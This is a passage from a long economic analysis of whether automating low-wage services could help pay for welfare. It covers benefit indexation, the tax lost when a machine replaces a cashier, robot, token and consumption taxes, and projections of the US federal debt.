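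| Change in the deficit, percent of value added | Services follow demand | Services fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| New capital is foreign-owned, taxed in the owner's country | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| New capital is foreign-owned, taxed where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| No new capital | +0.47 | −0.34 |

With no new capital, public services become almost 6 percent cheaper relative to market goods, because teachers and carers earn less. Lower wages for these workers are presumably not what people have in mind when they hope that automation will pay for welfare.

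When public services follow demand, the deficit rises by 0.92 points if each automated task at first saves 30 percent, slightly more than if it saves 20 percent. This is because a more productive machine makes the country richer, and under this rule public services grow along with it.

The model's most important omission is unemployment. If some displaced workers don't find new jobs, the government loses the tax on their wages and pays them benefits, so Bastani and colleagues think their results probably understate the pressure on budgets. The model also has no investment, so it treats everything the country produces as consumption, including output that in reality replaces worn-out machines. Governments collect little consumption tax on new machines, so the model probably overstates what they would gain from a boom in robots.

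Other omissions work in the opposite direction. New kinds of jobs could keep the labour share from falling as far. A progressive income tax would raise more revenue as wages grew, unless the government raised its thresholds just as fast. Some of the gain may be unusually high profits, which would help the budget if governments taxed them more heavily than ordinary capital income.

### How governments raise benefits each year

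Cash benefits have no cost disease, because paying a pension takes hardly any labour. Their cost depends on indexation, the rule by which a government raises them each year. Benefits might follow prices, wages or GDP. Wages and GDP per person usually grow at similar rates, so the choice between those two matters little, but under automation they can grow at different rates. In the main scenario, wages grow by 2.8 percent, while value added, measured by the market goods it can buy, grows by 12.6 percent.

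A pension of €1,000 a month would stay at €1,000 in real terms if it followed prices. It would rise to €1,028 if it followed wages, and to €1,126 if it followed value added.

EU governments spent 17.6 percent of value added on cash benefits in 2023. In an extension of the model, Bastani and colleagues found that this share would fall by about 1.5 points if benefits followed wages and by about 2.0 points if they followed prices. Both falls are larger than the 0.87-point rise in the deficit from public services and taxes. The next table adds the two effects and applies the same method to the case of fixed services.

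| Change in the deficit, percent of value added | Services follow demand | Services fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits follow GDP | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| Benefits follow wages | −0.7 | −3.3 |
| Benefits follow prices | −1.1 | −3.7 |

The budget gets worse in only one of the six cases, which supports the claim much more than the paper's headline result does. Automation could therefore ease the pressure on European budgets even if public services grew as fast as people wanted, provided that benefits followed wages.

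The gain comes at the expense of people who live on benefits. If benefits follow prices, pensioners get only cheaper services from automation, as in sense (a) of the claim. If benefits follow wages, pensioners keep up with workers, but both fall behind the owners of capital, so this rule also falls short of sense (b), in which benefits keep pace with average incomes. Only tying benefits to GDP satisfies sense (b), but then the deficit rises unless the government holds back public services.

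If benefits follow wages and services follow demand, a rise of only about 4 percent in benefit spending would wipe out the gain. Spending could rise that much if many displaced workers claimed unemployment benefit or retired early. Many governments also tax pensions, so they would lose some revenue as pensions shrank relative to the economy.

Denmark has already had growth of this kind. Danish firms earned more from patents, trademarks and other intangible property, which increased measured productivity but raised wages less than ordinary productivity growth does. According to Finansministeriet's *Opdateret mellemfristet forløb* (2025), the taxes paid by these firms and their investors improved the public finances. Public pay and benefits in Denmark follow private wages, so this growth presumably added little to public spending. The Danish case supports the second row of the table, although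 the growth came from intangible property rather than from replacing low-wage workers.

In British projections, indexation has a large effect on welfare spending over a longer period, even without a surge of automation. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which monitors the British government's finances, assumes that productivity will grow by 1.4 percent a year. In *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), it projects that welfare payments other than the state pension will be about 6 percent of GDP in 2075 if benefits rise with earnings, much the same as now, and about 3 percent if they rise with prices. Relative to workers' earnings, an unemployed or disabled person would then receive about half as much under the price rule as under the earnings rule. The OBR warns that this would affect relative poverty and people's willingness to work, but it has not tried to estimate the resulting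 costs.

The British state pension follows a more generous rule, the triple lock, which raises it each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 percent. The OBR expects the pension's cost to rise from 5 to about 9 percent of GDP by 2075. If the pension followed earnings alone, ageing would still raise the cost to about 7 percent. Growth can't make an individual's pension cheaper relative to wages under the triple lock, because the pension rises at least as fast as wages do.

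Income tax needs a similar rule for its thresholds. When thresholds rise more slowly than earnings, people gradually move into higher tax bands, which is called fiscal drag. Fraser of Allander Institute's *How far away is the UK from fiscal sustainability* (2026) notes that the OBR's long-run model excludes fiscal drag by assuming that thresholds rise with earnings. A government that let fiscal drag continue would collect more from any rise in wages, but workers would notice that growth was raising their tax rates.

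In the *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report*, Josephs and Miles (2026), two members of the OBR's leadership, cautiously concluded that higher productivity growth "could help" with the public finances. They showed one path for the national debt under higher productivity and another in which public spending also stays constant as a share of GDP.

### Low-wage services that the state buys

Automation is most likely to help pay for welfare where the state pays for low-wage work, such as elder care, or cleaning and catering in hospitals and schools. If a restaurant saves £1 by using a robot, the state gets only the tax on that saving, but if a council-funded care home saves £1 and competition makes it pass the saving on, the state saves the full £1. The state loses some of this if the displaced carers earn less and so pay less tax.

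The OBR puts Britain's public spending on adult social care, for disabled adults as well as the old, at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2030–31. Health and education together will cost about 12.3 percent. If 60 percent of the social care spending pays care workers, and 2 percent of the health and education spending pays cleaners and kitchen staff, their total pay would be about 1 percent of GDP. That is £30 billion a year in an economy of about £3 trillion, the size of Britain's today. This is a rough estimate, because the 60 percent and 2 percent shares are guesses.

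| Cost saving | Machines take over half the work | Machines take over all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £3 billion (0.1% of GDP) | £6 billion (0.2%) |
| 50% | £7.5 billion (0.25%) | £15 billion (0.5%) |
| 90% | £13.5 billion (0.45%) | £27 billion (0.9%) |

A saving of £7.5 billion is about 4 percent of what Britain spends on welfare payments other than the state pension, so it could pay for a modest increase in those payments but not for a new kind of benefit. The OBR expects the cost of the state pension to rise by 4 percent of GDP, and even the largest saving, £27 billion, is less than a quarter of that. If the guesses about pay are too low and the true pay bill is 1.7 percent of GDP, all the savings would be about 70 percent larger, but the largest would still cover less than two fifths of the rise in pension costs.

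The evidence so far doesn't support claims of larger savings. Robots in Japanese nursing homes seem to have improved care, but the homes needed as many staff as before.

A government could also keep its budget the same and make welfare more generous by providing more care. In Britain, means tests and strict eligibility rules keep down the cost of social care, so many people who want help probably don't get it. If machines took over half of the carers' work at half the cost, the money that now pays for three hours of care would pay for four.

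The results of Bastani and colleagues' model seem at first to contradict this. If services follow demand, automating both public services and the market sector increases the deficit more than automating the market sector alone. When market automation rises by 5 points, the deficit rises by 0.83 percent of value added if public services don't automate further, and by 0.92 percent if they automate just as much. The increase is larger with public automation in the EU as a whole and in all but two of its member countries.

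In the model, cheaper services save the government money. But the workers replaced by automation produce something else, so the economy grows, and all of the additional income goes to lightly taxed capital. The government expands its services and benefits in line with the larger economy, which costs more than the cheaper services save.

The result depends on that last assumption. If the government holds public services fixed, automating them improves the budget by about half a percent of value added. Automation also improves the budget if services follow demand but cash benefits follow wages, since automating public services doesn't raise wages in this model. Under that rule, the deficit is about 0.2 points smaller in the scenario with public automation than in the one without it. A government that automates its care homes and hospital kitchens can therefore keep the saving if it doesn't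 raise other spending in response to the resulting growth.

Machines that help carers without replacing them are safer for the budget. Bastani and colleagues find that if a tool lets public employees get more done, services become cheaper and no income moves from wages to capital. The deficit then falls whether the amount of services is fixed or follows demand. An example would be a lifting device that let one carer do the work of two, provided the care home then looked after more people with the same staff.

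Health care offers larger potential savings. The OBR expects British health spending to rise from 8 to 13 percent of GDP by 2075, partly because it assumes that productivity in health care will keep growing more slowly than in the rest of the economy. Without that and other cost pressures, health spending would reach about 9 percent. The difference of 4 percent of GDP is more than four times the largest saving in the table. But cleaners and kitchen staff account for little of that difference, so machines would also have to raise the productivity of doctors and nurses.

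## How much tax automated work yields

The US government taxes a cashier's wage every time a shop pays her. When a machine replaces her, the government collects tax on the shop's saving only if it becomes somebody's taxable income.

### A cashier and the machine that replaces her

Suppose a single cashier without children earns $31,000 a year, a little below the average for the job. Under the federal rules for 2026:

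- She and her employer each pay payroll tax of 7.65 percent, which funds Social Security and part of Medicare. Together they pay $4,740.
- She pays no income tax on the first $16,100 of her wage, 10 percent on the next $12,400 and 12 percent on the last $2,500, which makes $1,540.

The federal government gets about $6,280 in all, or about 19 percent of the $33,370 the shop spends on the cashier (her wage plus the employer's half of the payroll tax).

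A machine then does her work for $20,000 a year, including repairs, power and the return that investors require. The shop saves $13,370, or 40 percent. If it keeps the saving as profit, it pays corporate tax at 21 percent, or $2,810. The other $10,560 belongs to the shareholders. The top tax rate on dividends is 23.8 percent, but pension funds, charities and foreigners hold most American shares and pay little or none of it. If people who pay that top rate own a quarter of the shares, the dividend tax brings in another $630. In total, the treasury collects about $3,440, or 26 percent of the saving.

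If competition forces the shop to cut its prices instead, its profit stays the same and it pays no extra tax. Its customers pay no tax on what they save on groceries.

| Change in yearly federal tax revenue | Saving becomes profit | Saving becomes lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier finds a job at the same pay | +$3,400 | $0 |
| Cashier finds a job at $25,000 | +$1,900 | −$1,600 |
| Cashier finds no job | −$2,800 | −$6,300 |

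The table leaves out tax on the machine's $20,000 cost. That money mostly pays people who build and repair machines, and they would otherwise have earned taxable income making something else.

If the cashier finds no job, she can also claim unemployment benefit. At half her wage for 26 weeks, this costs $7,750. In the first year, public budgets lose about $10,600 if the shop keeps the saving, and $14,000 if it passes the saving on to customers. Later she might receive food assistance of up to about $3,600 a year.

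The column for lower prices may understate tax revenue. The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2 percent a year. If it still meets that target when groceries get cheaper, other prices and incomes must rise slightly faster, and the government taxes those incomes. Federal revenue is about 17 percent of GDP. At that rate, the $13,370 would eventually bring in about $2,300 in federal revenue.

### Why low-paid workers cost the treasury less to lose

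If the cashier never works again, the tax on profit makes up for her lost taxes only if the machine saves at least 73 percent of what she cost. That is demanding, but an almost free machine would do it. If an analyst on $200,000 never worked again, no machine could save enough to make up for the lost taxes. She and her employer pay about $65,400 in federal tax, which is 31 percent of what she costs. Even if software did her work at no cost, the tax on the extra profit would be only about $55,000.

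Parents on low wages pay even less. If the cashier is a single mother with one child, she gets a child tax credit of $2,200 and about $3,300 from the earned income tax credit, which tops up the wages of low-paid workers. Together these roughly cancel the payroll and income tax that she and her employer pay, so the treasury loses almost no net revenue if she stops working, though she then needs more help from other programmes.

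The Congressional Budget Office publishes average federal tax rates for households, combining income, payroll, corporate and excise taxes. Its estimates for the years just before the pandemic were roughly as follows.

| Households by income | Average federal tax rate |
|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 0 to 1% |
| Second fifth | 8 to 9% |
| Middle fifth | 13% |
| Fourth fifth | 17% |
| Richest fifth | 24% |
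| Top 1 percent | 30% |

Automation therefore threatens the tax base much less in low-wage services than in office work. At the single cashier's tax rate, all 28.9 million low-wage service workers and their employers would pay about $220 billion a year, or 4 percent of federal revenue. Credits for children make the true figure lower, so this is about the most the government could lose directly if none of these workers ever worked again.

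Revenue can even rise when income moves to richer people. Ten cashiers cost their employers about $334,000 and yield $63,000 in tax. If the same money went to an executive already in the top tax bracket, the government would collect about $134,000. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, makes this point about AI in general, and adds that greater inequality could lead people to demand more redistribution. The economist Eugene Steuerle writes that American taxes on capital income have fallen a great deal since 1980, and that growing inequality was the main limit on the lost revenue.

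But the tax depends on how the rich receive the money. If the $334,000 becomes profit for a company that a charity owns, the government gets only the corporate tax of $70,000. A shareholder whose shares rise in value pays no tax on the gain until she sells them, and if she dies first, her heirs owe no income tax on the gain up to her death.

### How lightly the government taxes machines

The top federal tax rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimate a wider gap, with an effective rate of around 25 percent on labour and closer to 5 percent on equipment and software. Michel quotes their estimate in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* to dispute the popular view that the government undertaxes capital.

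The 5 percent rate is far below the 21 percent corporate tax because firms can deduct the cost of many machines in the year they buy them. Suppose a shop buys a machine for $10,000. The deduction cuts its tax bill by $2,100. A year later the machine is worn out and has brought in $11,000, a 10 percent return that is just enough to make the investment worthwhile. The shop pays 21 percent of the $11,000 in tax, or $2,310. In effect, the government paid 21 percent of the price and received 21 percent of the proceeds. It and the shop each earned 10 percent on their share, so the tax did not lower the shop's rate of return.

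If the machine brings in $15,000, the shop pays $3,150 in tax. The extra $840 is a true tax of 21 percent on the $4,000 above the normal return. The corporate tax therefore collects a fair amount from machines that save a lot and almost nothing from machines that barely pay for themselves, however many cashiers they replace.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu denies that the tax code favours automation. He wrote the paper for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on business. Firms can always deduct wages in full, he argues, and a 2025 tax law lets them do the same for short-lived assets, but they must spread the deductions for most long-lived assets, such as buildings, over many years. He is right about the firm's tax bill, but the cashier also pays tax on her wage, while many investors pay little on their return. Still, most of a machine's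 price goes to the people who made it, who pay tax like anyone else, so the tax advantage of machines over workers is probably smaller than the gap between 25 and 5 percent suggests.

### Estimates for the whole budget

The published estimates all concern AI or automation in general. In July 2026, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale University projected that rapid growth from AI, with GDP growing by 3.3 percent a year, would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, or 3.3 percent. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* quotes their finding that the gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their present shares of income. If AI adds only slowly to growth, revenue hardly changes. Axios points out that the expected deficit for 2030 is $2.2 trillion, about ten times the gain in the rapid scenario.

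*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, is more pessimistic. It sets out four scenarios, based on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. It also distinguishes between AI that replaces all human labour and AI that displaces 10 percent of the workforce. If AI companies charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the tax rate on labour. If AI is cheap and widely available, profits shrink and prices fall, so tax receipts could drop even if the country produces as much as before. Even if displaced workers find jobs with similar pay, Price and Suresh expect a budget shock as large as that of a recession.

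Much of this pessimism comes from the kind of workers involved. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a RAND brief from November, estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of American working hours over 15 years, and that lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be hit hardest. For cashiers, the corporate tax rate would not need to double, since the current 21 percent already exceeds the 19 percent of the cost of employing them that goes to tax. But a kitchen robot costs far more to run than software, so much less of a cook's wage would become profit.

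The RAND studies also differ in how much revenue they attribute to labour. Price and Suresh say individual income and payroll taxes brought in 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. Wenger puts labour taxes at about two thirds. The lower figure is the better guide, because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and small-business profits.

In *Automation and Taxation*, the economists Kerstin Hötte, Angelos Theodorakopoulos and Pantelis Koutroumpis studied 19 European countries between 1995 and 2016. Until 2007, the spread of industrial robots coincided with lower tax revenue and a shift from taxes on capital to taxes on goods. They found no such loss from 2008 onward. They concluded that the effect depends on the technology and on how far it has spread. Nearly all robots in that period were in factories, so the study provides little direct evidence about shops and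 care homes.

### The reply that the tax base will hold

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, argues that the worry about lost tax revenue is overstated. According to its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the labour share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year before revenue dropped below the previous year's $4.7 trillion. For revenue to stay below that level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21 percent. It has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

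This is a very low bar. In ITIF's calculation, revenue would otherwise grow by more than 4 percent within a year, to $4.9 trillion, and much of that rise is inflation. If revenue stayed the same in dollars, the government could not pay the next year's nurses and soldiers. By ITIF's formula, a 5-point fall in the labour share would reduce revenue by about 0.85 percent of GDP, or $260 billion a year in today's economy. But the formula leaves out tax on the profits that replace the wages, so it overstates the loss.

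A large fall in the labour share also looks more plausible than ITIF suggests. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. With ITIF's formula, federal revenue then falls from 17 to about 14.5 percent of GDP. But GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so revenue in dollars is still 12 percent higher.

### Why the estimates differ in sign

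A simple condition explains most of the disagreement. If displaced workers find other jobs, automation raises revenue when, approximately,

g × t > d × (τL − τK)

Here g is the extra GDP in percent, t is revenue as a share of GDP, d is the fall in the labour share in percentage points, and τL and τK are the tax rates on labour and capital income. The left side is the revenue gained from growth, and the right side is the revenue lost because income moves from wages to capital.

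The inputs for American low-wage services come from the earlier calculations with a 50 percent cost saving. Without new capital, GDP rises by about 2 percent and the labour share falls by 3.5 points. With ample new capital, GDP rises by about 8 percent and the labour share falls by 2.5 points, but about 2.5 points of the GDP increase only replace worn-out machines and yield little tax. The table uses federal revenue of 17 percent of GDP.

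| Yearly change in federal revenue | Capital taxed 15 points less than labour | Capital and labour taxed equally |
|---|---|---|
| No new capital | −$60 billion | +$105 billion |
| Ample new capital | +$170 billion | +$290 billion |

The left column fits machines that earn only a normal return, on which investors pay little tax. The right column is closer to the case in which money once paid as low wages becomes unusually high profits. Three of the four results are positive, but all four assume that every displaced worker finds another job at the going wage.

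RAND's bad scenarios drop that assumption, and they involve better-paid people, whose taxes are harder to replace. Iselin and Nunn get a positive result because they assume faster growth. ITIF compares revenue with the year before, while the others compare it with what it would have been without AI. In Bastani and colleagues' model of the European Union, revenue also rises, but public spending rises more.

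Official forecasts may also already include some of the growth from automation. Muresianu notes that the Congressional Budget Office assumes productivity will grow 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year. It projects a large deficit even with that growth, and AI might do no more than help the country reach that rate.

### Taxes on consumption

If existing taxes collect too little from automation, a government can change them. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) is the most systematic guide to the options. It is about an economy where machines can eventually do nearly all valuable work, but some of its results also help with the narrower case of automating low-wage services.

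One of them is a ceiling on what taxes on labour can raise. When tax rates go up, people work less, so beyond some rate revenue falls. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the largest possible revenue from labour as a share of output is

s ÷ (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. With ε at 0.5, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 56.5 percent, about what automating all low-wage services would cause without new capital, lowers the ceiling from 46 to 44 percent of output. A fall to 45 percent, as in the extreme AI scenario, lowers it to 37 percent. All American taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP, so automating low-wage services would not bring the country near this limit. But reaching the ceiling would take a tax rate of 77 percent at today's labour share, which no government is likely to try.

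Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on consumption taxes as labour matters less. They prove that a constant tax on consumption at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ ÷ (1 + τ) on wages plus a one-time tax at that same rate, τ ÷ (1 + τ), on existing wealth. With a consumption tax of 25 percent, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, as if the government had taken 20 percent of the money beforehand. This applies to both a cashier's wage and the savings of somebody who owns a thousand kitchen robots. Because the rate is the same every year, the tax gives nobody a reason to invest less.

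Consumption is about two thirds of American GDP, so each percentage point of a tax on all of it would raise about $200 billion a year, nearly as much as the gain in the Yale team's rapid scenario. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the rate would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all existing taxes. Muresianu also favours a value-added tax, the usual form of consumption tax outside the United States, to reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax.

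A tax on spending takes a larger share of income from poor people, because they spend nearly everything they earn. Korinek and Lockwood address this by pairing the tax with equal payments to everyone. Suppose a cashier spends $27,000 a year and an investor spends $273,000. A 10 percent tax raises $2,700 from the cashier and $27,300 from the investor. If the government then gives each of them half the total, or $15,000, the cashier ends up $12,300 ahead instead of $2,700 behind.

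Low-wage services are particularly hard to tax because people can cook and clean for themselves without paying tax on that work. A tax on restaurant meals or robot cleaning would push some people to do more housework, even where a machine is far more efficient. High rates would also encourage evasion, which is already easy for someone who cleans houses for cash.

### Taxes on capital and rents

Economists call income a rent if it exceeds what the recipient needs to make an activity worthwhile. In the burger town, a robot maker without competitors could charge $2.90 a meal for a machine that cost $1.80 a meal to supply. If the other $1.10 is pure rent, the government could take most of it and the company would still supply the machine. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing rents heavily but not taxing the normal return to capital, because a tax on the normal return makes people build fewer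 machines.

Economic rents are hard to recognise from outside. The prospect of earning the $1.10 may have persuaded investors to fund ten years of research, including research at rival firms that failed. If so, a high tax would discourage the next such project. Economic rents are easier to recognise in land, because nobody can produce more of it. If cheaper services let tenants pay higher rents in a crowded city, a tax on land values would recover part of the gain without reducing the amount of land.

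The advice not to tax the normal return on capital rests on a proof that replacing a capital income tax with a consumption tax could make everyone better off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes. A displaced cashier fits neither assumption, since her earning power has dropped and a bank is unlikely to lend to her. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that without these assumptions the change might not help everyone. They also accept some tax on capital when a government can't raise consumption taxes high enough and wealth is very unequal. That exception may matter more than the general advice in a country like the United States, which has no large federal consumption tax.

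Higher taxes on capital income have a practical advantage because governments already have systems to collect them. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that taxing capital income more would probably work better than a new tax on AI alone. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah says that raising corporate taxes may be easier. Existing taxes already collect some of the gains, according to Fortune (2026). Loudoun County in Virginia lowered residents' taxes in 2025, partly because data centres pay so much property tax.

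ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment and research, and notes that American chip firms spend about 17.7 percent of their revenue on research. The objection is serious if the tax falls on the normal return to investment. It applies much less to a tax that lets firms deduct all investment immediately but not interest, because such a tax in principle falls only on rents, the returns above the normal level. Muresianu supports full deductions for the same reason.

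Taxing automated low-wage services would raise modest sums. If machines took over all this work at half the cost and every dollar saved became corporate profit, raising the corporate tax rate from 21 to 28 percent would bring in another $38 billion a year. To fully replace the taxes of a cashier who never works again, the government would have to take 47 percent of what the shop saves by automating the job. A higher rate also collects nothing from a firm that reports no profit. Brookings describes a hypothetical future in which AI companies report little taxable profit because they reinvest most of their surplus.

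### Robot and token taxes

A growing number of proposals would tax the technology itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, robotaxis and employers who automate, among others. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, OpenAI warned in an April 2026 paper that lost jobs mean lost payroll taxes, and asked governments to look at taxing automation. OpenAI also suggested relying more on taxes on capital and creating a public wealth fund. Social Security is vulnerable to a loss of payroll taxes, but Medicaid and food assistance draw on general revenue.

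The effect of a robot tax depends on how much the machine saves. Suppose the government charges $6,280 a year for any machine that replaces a cashier, the same amount of tax she brought in. The $20,000 machine then costs $26,280. That is still $7,090 less than she costs, so the shop buys it and the treasury recovers its loss. With the tax, a $30,000 machine costs more than the cashier, so the shop keeps her.

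The country is better off keeping the worker in her job if she would not have found another, because the machine would have saved only $3,370 a year and she would have stopped producing anything. If she could have moved straight to an equally useful job, the tax wastes $3,370 a year. A robot tax therefore makes most sense against so-so automation in places where displaced workers have few alternatives. It works there by stopping firms from buying machines, so it raises little money.

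The best-known theoretical study reaches a similar conclusion. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that a government should tax robots until the workers who can no longer change occupation have retired. The tax supports those workers' wages, which reduces inequality at a lower cost than income tax alone would. After that, the best tax rate on robots is zero, because younger people can choose their training with robots in mind. By this reasoning, a robot tax can help today's cashiers temporarily but is a poor way to fund welfare permanently.

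Muresianu objects that slowing down a technology makes a country poorer, and asks readers to imagine a nineteenth-century tax designed to hold back the railways. The comparison is fair for machines that save a great deal, but weaker for a self-checkout till that saves the shop 9 percent and moves the scanning to the customer. Robots are also hard to define for tax purposes. Officials would have to decide whether a dishwasher, a self-checkout till or software that plans shifts counts as one, and manufacturers would design their products to fall outside the definition.

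Korinek and Lockwood avoid part of this problem by taxing the service instead of the machine. A family that hires a cleaning robot would pay tax on each visit, as with an ordinary sales tax. A hotel that used the same robot would not pay, so the tax would not affect how it cleans its rooms. Korinek and Lockwood would likewise tax tokens only when consumers buy them. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that an AI model reads or produces, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Even if businesses also paid it, a token tax would raise little from low-wage services, where most of the cost of automation is likely to be motors, batteries and repairs.

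Taxes on machines become central only in their most distant scenario, in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. Consumption taxes would then leave most of the economy untaxed. In the simplest version of their model, the government should take about 4 percent of the AI's capital each year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future, and let the rest grow. Other plausible assumptions raise the figure to 11 percent. These results don't apply if robots have taken over kitchens and care homes but most other people still work and spend their pay.

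### Public funds that own shares

A government can also own part of the companies that gain from automation. Korinek and Lockwood like public investment funds because they act as insurance. If the machines disappoint, the fund earns an ordinary return and the government still collects income tax. If profits soar while wages shrink, the fund earns more just when the income tax brings in less. Investors have no reason to build fewer machines as long as the government buys its shares at a fair price.

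A public fund that paid each of 250 million American adults $1,000 a year would be expensive to set up. The payments would total $250 billion a year, so at a yearly payout of 4 percent the fund would need $6.25 trillion, about a fifth of GDP. If the government borrows the money to buy shares, it gains only what the shares earn above the interest on the debt, and it takes on the risk that they fall. Share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect from automation, so a fund that buys late does well only if profits exceed those expectations. Altman's 2021 plan avoided the purchase by having companies pay part of their tax in shares, but existing shareholders would still bear the cost, as with any other tax on their companies.

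A fund would also have to own shares in the companies that profit from automation. Most restaurants and cleaning firms have no publicly traded shares, and the companies that gain most from automating them may be foreign robot makers. If competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, as it probably would in much of this sector, neither the restaurants nor their suppliers earn extra profit, and the fund has nothing more to pay out.

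## Whether the extra revenue covers benefits and displaced workers

The US government spends far more than it collects, so any extra revenue from automation would first have to fill part of that gap. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Several groups of economists estimated in 2026 how much growth from AI could slow this rise. Their projections cover AI in general, so estimating the effect of automating low-wage services requires scaling them down or doing a separate calculation.

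### Four scenarios for the American debt

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) added faster growth to the CBO's forecast and kept tax and benefit rules unchanged. The CBO expects total factor productivity (TFP) in private business to grow by 1.1 percent a year. The last column compares the debt after 30 years with the CBO's forecast of 175 percent of GDP.

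| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Workers lost | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt, in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | −39 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | none | the richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | the richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
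| Mass permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% | owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 |

Rising inequality helps the budget because the richest fifth pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The temporary job losses do not affect the debt, but only because Dynan and colleagues assume that other people make up for the lost labour by working more or better. They also leave out the extra benefits that jobless people would claim.

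The scenario with mass job loss has twice as much extra growth, but the debt falls no further because all the new income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues assume is taxed at about 15 percent. If well-paid workers shared in the gain, the debt would fall by 94 points and end up lower than it is today. People who keep their jobs earn no more than they would without AI. About 10 million others are out of work, and many of them lose the health insurance their jobs provided.

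Even with a reduction of 49 percentage points, the debt rises from 101 to 126 percent of GDP. So in all four scenarios, the government has a smaller debt problem but still no spare money.

### Where the 39 points come from

When everyone gains, 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 come from revenue.

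With GDP 16 percent higher, tax revenue is about 17 percent higher. But if spending also rose by 16 percent, the government would be hardly any closer to a balanced budget.

Spending lags for several reasons. Social Security pensions follow prices once a person has retired, so faster wage growth doesn't raise them. Fewer people are poor enough for Medicaid. The CBO also assumes that growth has no effect on Medicare spending for the first ten years. The budgets Congress sets each year for areas such as defence, roads and research shrink from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056.

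The estimate therefore mostly supports the claim in sense (a), where benefits are fixed in real terms. If all federal spending kept pace with incomes, as benefits do in sense (b), the 30 points would disappear, and the debt would reach about 166 percent of GDP instead of 175. Making the country 16 percent richer would then do very little for the budget. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory", because Congress has kept most spending outside the largest programmes roughly stable relative to GDP for decades.

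Some of the 30 points come from defence and other spending that isn't welfare, so a government could still raise pensions in line with wages while letting those other budgets grow more slowly than wages.

Automating low-wage services would have a much smaller effect than the scenario where everyone gains. If machines did all of this work at half the cost, TFP would rise once by about 1.8 percent, compared with about 12 percent over 30 years in that scenario. If the fall in debt is proportional to the rise in TFP, the debt would end up 6 to 10 points lower, depending on how early the robots spread. If spending kept pace with GDP, it would be only about 2 points lower.

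### Why other estimates are more hopeful

Three estimates for the same half point of extra growth give quite different levels of debt after about 30 years.

| Estimate | Debt without the extra growth | Debt with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 2025 | 156% of GDP | 113% | 43 points |
| Lustig and colleagues, April 2026 | 172% | 124% | 48 points |
| Dynan and colleagues, July 2026 | 175% | 136% | 39 points |

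*Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported the CBO's figure of 113 percent. That figure looks best mainly because the outlook was better in 2025. The forecast without extra growth has since worsened by almost 20 points.

The two estimates from 2026 differ on how faster growth affects government spending. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, assume that it has no effect on Medicare, Medicaid or the yearly budgets for 30 years. Dynan and colleagues assume that health spending per patient rises with GDP per person after the first decade, and that the yearly budgets catch up with GDP growth at about the same time. Dynan and colleagues' assumption is more realistic because of the cost disease. So the hopeful estimate depends even more on the government spending a shrinking share of national income.

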